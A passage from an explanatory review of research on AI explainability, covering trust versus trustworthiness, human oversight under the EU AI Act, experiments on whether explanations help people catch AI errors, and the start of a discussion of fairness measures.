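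Later research supports a weak version of the hypothesis. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and users' trust in it. They conclude that explainability helps to build trust but is neither the only factor nor the main one. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a review which found that explanations could raise clinicians' trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but that confusing ones had no effect or lowered it.

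Neither finding indicates whether the extra trust was deserved, which is why Kästner and colleagues turn from trust to trustworthiness.

### A two-part definition

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for an objective property of a system and others for people's perception of it. Kästner and colleagues' definition fits neither use exactly. On their account, a system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if:

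(a) the system works properly in that context, and

(b) the person would be justified in believing (a), if she came to believe it.

The phrase "works properly" is deliberately vague. It can include more than the system's written requirements, so a hiring system that treats candidates unfairly does not work properly even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. The "if" in the second condition allows a system to be trustworthy to someone who does not trust it, because the condition depends on the evidence she has rather than the impression she has formed.

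The two conditions correspond to a distinction that *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds in the philosophical literature. Well-grounded trust matches what a system can do, while justified trust rests on good evidence. Either can occur without the other. Someone who trusts a good system on a hunch has well-grounded trust by luck, and someone who trusts a bad system because of misleading test results has justified trust that is not well-grounded.

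Kästner and colleagues illustrate their definition with three cases. In the first, an engineer has developed a system for detecting cancer and understands it in detail, but his friend, an oncologist, knows nothing about how it works. Kästner and colleagues conclude that the system may be trustworthy to the engineer but not to the oncologist.

If trustworthiness depends partly on a person's evidence, the same tumour detector can be trustworthy for an engineer and untrustworthy for an oncologist. But an engineer can understand every component of the detector and still not know how often it misses a tumour in a particular hospital. He would have to learn that from tests. If the oncologist had read the test results, she would have good evidence too, even without understanding the components. The example works only if he has such results and she does not.

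In the second case, a judge greatly trusts a system that assesses defendants, but the system is racist. The system fails the first condition, so it is untrustworthy however good the judge's evidence seems. Convincing but selective statistics from its makers might excuse the judge, but they would not make the system trustworthy.

In the third, an elderly driver who is suspicious of new technology does not trust her navigation system, even though it meets both conditions and she knows that it is accurate. A better explanation of how it chooses a route would probably change little, because her distrust does not come from a lack of evidence.

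### Why trustworthiness should come first

Ideally, a system would be trustworthy and people would trust it. Kästner and colleagues give practical, moral and long-term reasons for developers to put trustworthiness first.

The practical reason for making trustworthiness the goal, rather than trust, is that developers have more control over it. They can make a system work properly and supply evidence that it does, whereas trust also depends on a person's temperament, past experience and friends' opinions. This reason is not very strong, since Kästner and colleagues themselves count clever marketing among the causes of trust, and the company that sells a system controls its marketing.

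The moral reason is that an untrustworthy system either ends up without users' trust or, worse, keeps trust it does not deserve. Where a court must use a system, it seems that a fair one will usually do less wrong than a racist one, even if nobody trusts either. If judges were free to ignore a system they did not trust, its fairness would make no difference, and the developers of a fair system would have to earn the judges' trust before it could help anyone.

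In the long term, people tend to lose trust in a bad system when it fails, and they can come to trust a good one as they use it. But this assumes that they find out about failures. The lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so it could keep trusting the network despite many mistakes.

Kästner and colleagues then argue that explanations promote trustworthiness even where they do not promote trust:

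1. A system is trustworthy to a person only if she would be justified in believing that it works properly.
2. A sufficient understanding of a system often helps to justify such a belief.
3. Accurate explanations can provide that understanding.
4. So accurate explanations can make a system more trustworthy to her.

They call this a theoretical point that does not depend on psychological experiments, because whether a belief would be justified is a question for philosophy. That is true of the first two premises, but somebody has to test whether a given explanation actually gives a given oncologist any understanding. The second premise is also only that understanding often helps, so other evidence might work just as well.

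### Trust as not checking

Ferrario and Loi reach a different verdict because they define trust differently. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), they treat trust as willingness to rely on something with little or no monitoring. A physician who checks every diagnosis an AI system gives her does not trust it much, even if she says in a questionnaire that she does. One advantage of this account is that researchers can measure monitoring, for instance by counting how often she orders a second test.

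Ferrario and Loi separate three forms of trust. Simple trust is relying on a system without monitoring it and without any belief about whether it is trustworthy. Reflective trust is just the belief that it is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines the two. The ideal is paradigmatic trust in which good evidence justifies the belief and the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, so that the physician would not have believed in a worse system. They describe four physicians:

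| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy** | The trained physician, who has learned the system's error patterns | The careful physician, who finds it useful but watches for obvious errors |
| **No such belief** | The naive enthusiast, who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | The sceptic, who started last week and has never used it |

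On this account, explainability fosters trust if and only if it helps to justify people's belief that the system is trustworthy, and this belief leads them to monitor the system less. For example, if a physician stops checking a system because she isn't free to check it, her behaviour has nothing to do with trust, even if she has read excellent test results.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations show users that a system is reliable or let them monitor it less. Users learn how reliable a system is from test results, not from explanations. Reading an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is also a way of monitoring the system. Since more monitoring means less trust by definition, a physician who examines the highlighted pixels in every image trusts the system less than one who simply accepts the diagnosis.

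One objection is that developers may have used explanations to find and remove faults before the hospital bought the system, which would give a patient some reason to trust it. Ferrario and Loi reply that tests of the improved system then justify that trust, regardless of how the developers found the faults. They add that nobody should consider an explainable model tested only a few times more reliable than an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

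Their reply shows that trust does not require explanations, but explanations may still contribute to it. Evidence that a Covid-19 model relies on the lungs and not on text markers on the X-ray would be a reason, beyond its test results, to expect it to work in other hospitals. A physician could examine that evidence once, before using the model, and then justifiably check the model less.

Ferrario and Loi think explanations can also foster another kind of trust, which patients place in a "dyad" of a physician and an AI system working together. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about a patient's skin lesion. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than physicians with his experience. Then an explanation shows that the pixels that most influenced the system were far from the lesion. He follows his own judgment, so the patient benefits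 from the explanation without seeing it.

This resolves the apparent paradox that the public can trust medical AI only if it can trust physicians not to trust AI completely. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) mentions research that treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes, so that a person can have a lot of both. A careful physician expects the system to help and also watches for its mistakes, which a single scale from distrust to trust can't describe well.

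The argument about dyads depends on whether explanations help physicians catch more errors. Ferrario and Loi consider this plausible and call for experiments. They suggest that patients can treat explainability as a rough sign of a reliable dyad, because hospitals rarely publish data on how well individual physicians work with AI. The sign may be weak, since a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations add only a little to the benefit of AI advice alone.

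### Reasons a person can state, or a reliable source

Kästner and colleagues mention in a footnote that they rely on an "internalist" notion of justification. Roughly, an internalist thinks that a belief is justified only if the person has access to good reasons for it, so that she could state them if someone asked. A reliabilist thinks it is enough that the belief comes from a source that is usually right. Unlike in computational reliabilism, the belief here is that the system works properly, not that one of its outputs is true. The choice affects which systems are trustworthy to the oncologist:

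| Why the oncologist believes the detector works | Justified if she needs reasons she can state? | Justified if a reliable source is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| It has an elegant screen | No | No |
| Her hospital buys only well-tested equipment, though she has no idea that it does | No | Yes |
| She has read sound tests on patients like hers | Yes | Yes |
| She has seen a convincing explanation that is false | Yes, if she had no reason to doubt it | No |

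The second row favours reliabilism if the question is whether her patients are safe, but internalism if she has to defend her use of the detector to a patient, because she would have no reasons to give. The fourth row is awkward for internalism because a false explanation could make a detector that happens to work trustworthy to her. Kästner and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by speaking of accurate explanations, but their second condition does not require accuracy.

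The third row shows that even an internalist need not require an explanation because, as Ferrario and Loi point out, test results are reasons that a person can state. The oncologist who says "it found 97% of the tumours in a trial at three hospitals like ours" has given a good answer without describing how the detector works.

Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is enough. *Trust, Explainability and AI* (Baron, 2025) accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but argues that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have enough evidence from past cases to expect success in new ones. Baron's position seems better on the question of whether a system works.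 It does not help the refused applicant, who may accept that the lender's network usually works and still want to know why it refused her.

### Certificates and expert testimony

Most people will never read a trial report, so they rely on what others tell them. Suppose the engineer tells the oncologist that he tested the detector on 5,000 scans and that it missed 3% of the tumours. If she has good reason to think him competent and honest, she seems justified in believing that the detector works. The conversation has made the detector trustworthy to her without changing the detector itself.

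Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists manage their dependence on each other by trusting people who can take responsibility for what they say. An AI system cannot take responsibility, and because it is opaque, scientists rely on it blindly. If this is right, then even with the engineer's testimony, nobody can answer for the result.

Peters agrees that science needs trust between responsible people but denies that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility for a system's work. Koskinen requires that someone be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classifications and the criteria for individual ones. In the case of the cancer detector, this requirement seems too strict for some purposes and about right for others. The engineer can tell the oncologist which scans he used, who checked the diagnoses and whether any patients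 were children, which is what she needs to know to decide whether to use the detector at all. But he may be unable to tell her why it marked a particular shadow as a tumour. Expert testimony can therefore replace an explanation of how well a system works, but not an explanation of a single output that nobody understands.

Certification is a more organised form of testimony. A certificate can justify the oncologist's belief if the certifier is competent and independent, and tested the current version in conditions like hers. She needn't repeat the work, but she needs some reason to think these things are true. Alemi's patients presumably assumed somebody had checked her qualifications. A certificate covers only what the certifier examined. The judge's racist system might have a genuine certificate of accuracy, but it would still not work properly by Kästner and colleagues' definition.

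Like explanations, certificates can leave out the fact that matters. Their advantage is that an oncologist can use one without technical training. However, she can sometimes check an explanation against what she knows, as the dermatologist did when he saw that the system had looked at the wrong patch of skin.

### Trust that a system has not earned

Explanations can raise trust even in systems that don't deserve it. Several recent experiments suggest that people respond partly to the presence and style of an explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made 15 loan decisions with each AI system they used and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that took account of context and 4.22 with an interactive one. The presence of an explanation influenced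 novices most, while experts' trust was better matched to the systems.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* asked participants whether explanations had increased their trust in a model's predictions, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. Feature attributions scored highest at 0.54, followed by counterfactuals at 0.37 and rules at 0.30. A lender or hospital using this measure to choose explanations would pick attributions, although counterfactuals are much easier to check by running the model again.

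*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* varied the format of an AI system's explanations and the system's reliability in a test of medical diagnosis. Participants rightly trusted the reliable system more. The format also affected their trust, and this effect did not differ significantly between the reliable and unreliable systems. The format had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. A hospital could therefore change how much its staff trust a system by replacing a flowchart with a decision tree, without improving the system or their decisions.

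The clearest demonstration is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). "Trust junk" means displays that increase trust but have no meaningful connection to the model or its data. Correll and colleagues used records of 20,000 people who took the American bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer, between 1991 and 1997. They deliberately built a discriminatory model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, which is less accurate than predicting that everyone would pass (94.8%).

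Each participant saw the profiles of eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. A baseline group of 28 saw only the profile, the prediction and information about who made the model, including the name of a prestigious university. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group of 28 saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

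The added information was correct but did not help anyone judge whether the model was fair. Correll and colleagues left out the measures that would have exposed its unfairness, such as the importance of each input. For the similar candidates, they showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. It also wrongly followed the model at a higher rate, 89.3% compared with 75.3%. Average trust scores were 16.8 in the baseline group, 20.1 in the second and 25.3 in the third, and only the difference between the baseline and third groups was statistically significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9, and the other two groups both rated it at 4.8.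 Answers to questions about gender, bias in general and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned possible problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing.

The experiment had 83 participants and used an intentionally extreme model, so it cannot show how large the effect would be in a bank or hospital. The third group saw both more information and different kinds of information, so it is unclear which display persuaded them. But the experiment does show that true statements can raise trust in a system that plainly fails Kästner and colleagues' first condition. It also counts against their practical argument that designers have little control over trust, since a few extra charts increased it.

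The participants never saw an explanation of what drove the predictions. A faithful feature attribution would have attributed the predictions entirely to race and gender, and many participants would probably have lost trust in the model immediately. The charts in this experiment supported no claim about fairness, and the accuracy figure was useful only to someone who knew that a model passing everyone would have been more accurate. A regulator who receives a long report on a lender's network could similarly ask which claim about the network each page supports.

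## Human oversight and whether explanations help people catch errors

Trust matters because it affects what people do with a system's advice. Companies and lawmakers often rely on a human overseer to catch bad advice before it does harm. The argument for giving overseers explanations is that someone who can see a system's reasons will notice when they are bad. Grote argues that clinicians who don't know which features a model used can't tell whether those features make medical sense, so they don't know when to overrule it. Junior clinicians tend to defer to the model, which may also keep them from developing the expertise to correct it.

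Hospitals and lenders often buy AI systems because they expect the systems to make better decisions than human experts, yet they then ask the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

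- She has epistemic access, which means that she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- She has causal power, so that her action really changes the system or its effects.
- She has self-control, so that she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- She has fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce risks while giving other people's interests their due weight.

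To help the applicant whose missed payments were a bank's error, the loan officer must discover the error, have the authority to approve the loan despite the score, be alert enough to act, and care about getting the decision right. Dividing the 0.74 score into four shares helps only with the first of these, and only partly, because it directs her attention to the missed payments but doesn't show that the record is wrong. She learns that from the file, and she learns from her employer what will happen if she overrules the score.

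Sterz and colleagues chart how 16 factors affect the four conditions. They link explanations, and readable inputs and outputs, only to epistemic access, whereas training can help with all four. Oversight can therefore be useless even when the explanations are excellent. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars that almost never go wrong will find it hard to stay attentive. A manager who must correct an unfair hiring system, and also invite only the best candidates, may find that the two duties conflict. An employee who must file a report whenever she overrules a system may let a doubtful output pass to avoid justifying herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into work design, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions. It suggests that a motivating and satisfying job would make good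 intentions more likely.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, a lender that gives its loan officer no time or authority to overrule the network can't fairly blame her for the network's mistakes, even if her name is on the decision.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different things. As a result, it is impossible to tell from the definition alone whether a particular explanation gives an overseer enough knowledge. Someone has to measure whether people who receive the explanation catch more errors.

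### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not guarantee the loan officer an explanation of every score.

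*Article 14*, in the same European Commission edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect malfunctions
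- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

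Most of this corresponds to the four conditions. Understanding and interpretation belong to epistemic access, while the powers to override and stop the system belong to causal power and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find little about fitting intentions, since the law concerns what people do, not their motives. They also note that Article 14 mentions a system's output but not its input, even though the input can matter just as much. The loan officer could interpret the 0.74 correctly and still refuse a good applicant because the payment record was wrong.

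The duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks weak by itself, because the loan officer can know that she tends to agree too readily with the network and still not know which of its scores are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider of the network may warn about overreliance, but the lender decides how much time its loan officer has for each application.

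Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight is working. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for effective oversight, and for an overseer's understanding of a system's limits, as an unsolved problem. Zhang and colleagues, who also work through the case of an overseer trying to prevent harm, found in 2026 that "effectiveness" and "understandability" still lacked precise definitions. They add that techniques for different goals can conflict. Most of the goals they consider rely on feature attribution, but explanations in terms of human concepts seem more useful to an overseer deciding what to do.

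There is now more time to settle these questions, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the lender has until December 2027.

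### Appropriate reliance

An overseer's goal is usually called appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, call following wrong advice overtrust and ignoring right advice disuse. Trust, in the sense of a willingness to rely on a system, protects only against disuse. To avoid overtrust, people need to be able to find reasons not to rely on a particular output, which Peters and Visser call healthy distrust.

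It is important to count the two kinds of failure separately because a user can make more correct decisions overall while catching fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user accepts 75% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and rejects 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so she decides 65 cases correctly. If explanations make her accept 90% of the advice, again whether it is right or wrong, she accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, so she decides 74 cases correctly.

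The system alone would have scored 80. With explanations, the reviewer catches 2 of its 20 errors instead of 5, so she has become a worse overseer. An experimenter who looked only at the totals would report that explanations had improved her decisions by nine points.

In general, let *p* be the system's accuracy, *a* the share of right advice that the user accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Her own accuracy is

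$$C = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If she can't tell right advice from wrong, *a* and *b* are equal and the formula becomes *C* = (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1). When the system is right more than half the time, *C* rises with *a*, so anything that makes people more compliant will improve their scores, even an explanation with no useful content.

For the user to do better than the system alone, *C* must be greater than *p*, which requires

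$$(1-p)(1-b) > p(1-a)$$

A human overseer improves a system's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces by overruling correct answers. This becomes harder as systems improve. If a system is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and she wrongly rejects even 5% of its correct answers, she spoils about 50 of them and has only 10 errors to catch. The overseer of a very accurate system therefore has to overrule it rarely and for good reasons.

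A person and a system achieve "complementary performance" when they do better together than either would alone. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that this is a better goal than appropriate reliance as people usually define it. For example, a loan officer might follow a system's advice to approve two applications with identical details, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, her reliance was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nothing she could have known distinguished them. Fok and Weld suggest judging her strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate if she accepts advice when she can expect the system to do better than she would.

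In experiments, where researchers know the right answers, the number of errors that people catch is worth reporting, but catching errors is not the same as deciding well. Fok imagines two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with a system that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Both people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. The person who would be right 80% of the time alone reaches 82% accuracy with the system, and the person who would be right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%, because someone who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one.

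### What happened when researchers tested explanations

Early experiments often reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the system alone would usually have done even better. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with explained advice, but the system alone reached 87%. As in the example of the 100 cases, people could have improved just by agreeing with the system more often.

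Bansal and colleagues therefore ran a study with 1,626 participants in which the system was about as accurate as the people, so that blind agreement would gain them little. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. Everyone who had the system's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. The system classified 84% of the reviews correctly. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct decision and at least 50 cents more if they were right over 90% of the time, which they could not achieve just by copying the system.

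On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer. The last two scores did not differ significantly, and the other tasks gave the same result. In every condition, people with the system's help outperformed both the system and people working alone, so human oversight was useful, but explanations did not measurably improve it.

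The averages combined two opposite effects for beer reviews and logic questions. An explanation of the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% on the cases the system got wrong, perhaps because most people found those cases easy and had learned to be wary of the system.

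Better explanations did not solve the problem. In some conditions for the reviews, a researcher chose the most convincing phrases by hand, but this produced no significant improvement over LIME. For the logic questions, where no automatic method was good enough, a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, so participants read a competent argument for the system's answer even when it was wrong. The participants were online workers with little training, but doctors and loan officers would probably also find a good argument for a wrong answer persuasive.

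Clinicians can make the same mistake. In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Advice from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray. The researchers also gave them advice from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one.

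The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant, so explanations may have protected the clinicians slightly or not at all. Either way, clinicians who saw the biased advice and its explanation did much worse than they would have alone. This is strong evidence against relying on such explanations as a safeguard, because the trial tested trained professionals on the kind of fault that explanations are supposed to reveal.

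Explanations may also add little when a system works well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. Because the map always came last, that increase might also reflect looking at the scan again. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, so the more favourable results in this field warrant caution. The 2026 meta-analysis of AI decision support similarly found that explanations added only a little to the benefit of the AI's advice.

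Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can use sources and contradictions to check an answer, while a fluent argument may give them no way to do so.

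### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will just accept the AI's answer. This account is more hopeful than the view of some researchers that overreliance comes from biases nobody can do much about.

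Vasconcelos tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong advice. A maze suits this test because finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can check a route the system has drawn by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

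Fok turns this into a general claim: explanations help people and AI achieve complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. To support it, Fok sorts 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Comparisons | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
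| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

Most of the 24 failures used feature attributions for tasks such as predicting income or re-arrest. The five successes were on the maze, two kinds of factual question, and two sets of multiple-choice questions where people could interact with the system about its reasons.

The pattern is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, and whether an explanation "lets people verify" an answer is partly a matter of judgment. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, since an explanation could help people catch some serious errors without making the person and a very accurate system perform better together than the system does alone.

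Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends on the task, not the type of explanation. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia settles the question. If a system judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which may end by calling the film terrible. Even when the task is to decide whether a maze has a way out, a valid route proves that there is one, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one.

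Fok recognises that explanations can also reveal a fatal flaw. If a model's lung cancer diagnosis is based on a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. Similarly, the dermatologist saw that an AI system had examined the wrong patch of skin. Fok gives two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, systems often make mistakes for reasons that sound as plausible as good ones. Second, a system can give the right answer for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects its advice still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

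The lender's case is harder than a maze, because nobody can verify a prediction of default on the day the lender makes it. The loan officer can still check some of the facts behind the 0.74, although Fok's claim seems to imply that explaining the score to her is pointless. When the attribution points her to the missed payments, she can check the file and find the bank's error within minutes. This gives her a good reason to set the score aside, even though it doesn't confirm that the applicant will repay. So the claim is more defensible in a broader form, that an explanation helps someone catch errors if it leads to a check that is easier than assessing the whole case again. On this view, attributions would be useful for finding mistakes in an applicant's records, but much less useful for deciding whether the network gave the right weight to accurate records.

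This also affects how much it matters that an explanation is faithful to how the system works. Fok argues that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A route through the maze is good however the system found it. The loan officer, however, is checking the basis of a score, not the answer itself. If an unfaithful attribution pointed to the applicant's debts when the score depended on the missed payments, she would find the debts correctly recorded and approve the mistake with more confidence.

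### Other ways to help people catch errors

A confidence figure takes much less of the user's time than an explanation. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the system made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 on which it was less confident. Someone who checked only those 25 could have caught almost all of its errors. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate. Neural networks often produce inaccurate ones, so the researchers had to correct theirs first. Some errors, like the eighth, also come with high confidence, and people may be least likely to question these.

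Bansal and colleagues also tried using the system's confidence to decide what to explain. When confidence was high, the system highlighted only the evidence for its answer. When it was low, the system also highlighted the evidence for the alternative. As intended, people agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, apparently because doubting an answer was not enough to help them find a better one.

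A hospital can instead use uncertainty to divide work between doctors and a model. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared doctors with a model that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The model was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure, and vice versa. Results were better when the model read each X-ray first and passed the ones it was unsure about to a doctor than when either worked alone. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which a system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. Limiting people's choices this way made the joint decisions more accurate for some tasks.

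Under both methods, nobody reviews the cases on which the system is confident, so a systematic fault like the bias in the clinicians' trial could go unnoticed if the system were confident in the affected decisions. To catch such a fault, the lender would also have to send the loan officer a random sample of confident decisions.

Another approach is to ask users for their own judgment before showing them the system's advice. Once a judge has seen a high risk score, for example, she tends to notice the facts that agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If she has already formed a view, disagreeing with the system gives her a reason to look again. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for some time before they decide partly counters anchoring, but also makes them like the system less. Fok adds that such measures, known as cognitive forcing, take time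 and effort. A loan officer with a hundred applications a day may write down a hasty guess and then change it to match the score.

A system could also withhold its recommendation and present the evidence for and against each option. This would keep the overseer involved in the decision, because there would be no recommendation to simply agree with. However, it may not improve accuracy. On the logic questions, arguments for two answers did not make participants significantly more accurate than confidence figures did.

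People can also learn where a system tends to fail without an explanation of each output. Fok gives the example of photographers who know that a camera's automatic exposure goes wrong in snow and set it by hand there. Sterz and colleagues recommend training overseers on real errors, and Peters and Visser mention research that suggests that people be shown examples of a system's failures so that they don't expect too much of it. The lender could train the loan officer on past applications that the network got wrong. If it then mixed a few of these into her ordinary work, it could count how many she caught with and without explanations.

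## Fairness and the detection of discrimination

A loan officer who checks one application at a time may catch a wrong payment record and still not notice that the network refuses one ethnic group more often than another. This kind of discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and each applicant sees only one. Many researchers expect explanations to help people find and correct such discrimination. Whether explanations can do this depends partly on what makes a system fair, which is disputed.

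### Three ideas of fairness

Discussions of fairness often start from the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that people who accept this principle still disagree about which similarities matter. Suppose two applicants have the same payment record, debts and income, but a lender scores one at 0.82 and the other at 0.78 because the second lives in a mostly minority district. If only their finances matter, the lender has treated like cases differently. The lender could reply that the cases are not alike, because people in that district default more often.

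Fairness can also mean that some rate is equal across groups, such as the share of applicants a system approves or the share of its decisions that are wrong. Researchers can calculate these rates without deciding which individuals are alike, but they have to choose which rate to equalise.

A third idea is that a protected attribute such as ethnicity should have no causal influence on the decision. The lender's network never receives an applicant's ethnicity, so ethnicity has no direct influence, but it may still have an indirect one. If housing discrimination affected where her family settled, and her postcode lowers her score, then her ethnicity helped to lower it.

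Testing for causal influence means imagining the same person with a different ethnicity or sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that this makes sense. Men are more likely to study mathematics partly because people steer them towards it, so having studied mathematics may be part of what being a man means socially. If so, changing someone's sex while keeping their mathematics degree fixed would misdescribe both the sex and the degree. Weinberger replies that researchers can still study the effect of signals of race or sex, such as the name on an application.

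### Two groups of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from an ethnic majority (group A) and 1,000 from a minority (group B) apply to the lender. Let *D* = 1 mean that the network approves an applicant, and *Y* = 1 that the applicant would repay. Three common measures of fairness between the groups are:

$$\text{Equal approval: } P(D=1 \mid A) = P(D=1 \mid B)$$

$$\text{Equal opportunity: } P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, B)$$

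$$\text{Predictive parity: } P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, B)$$

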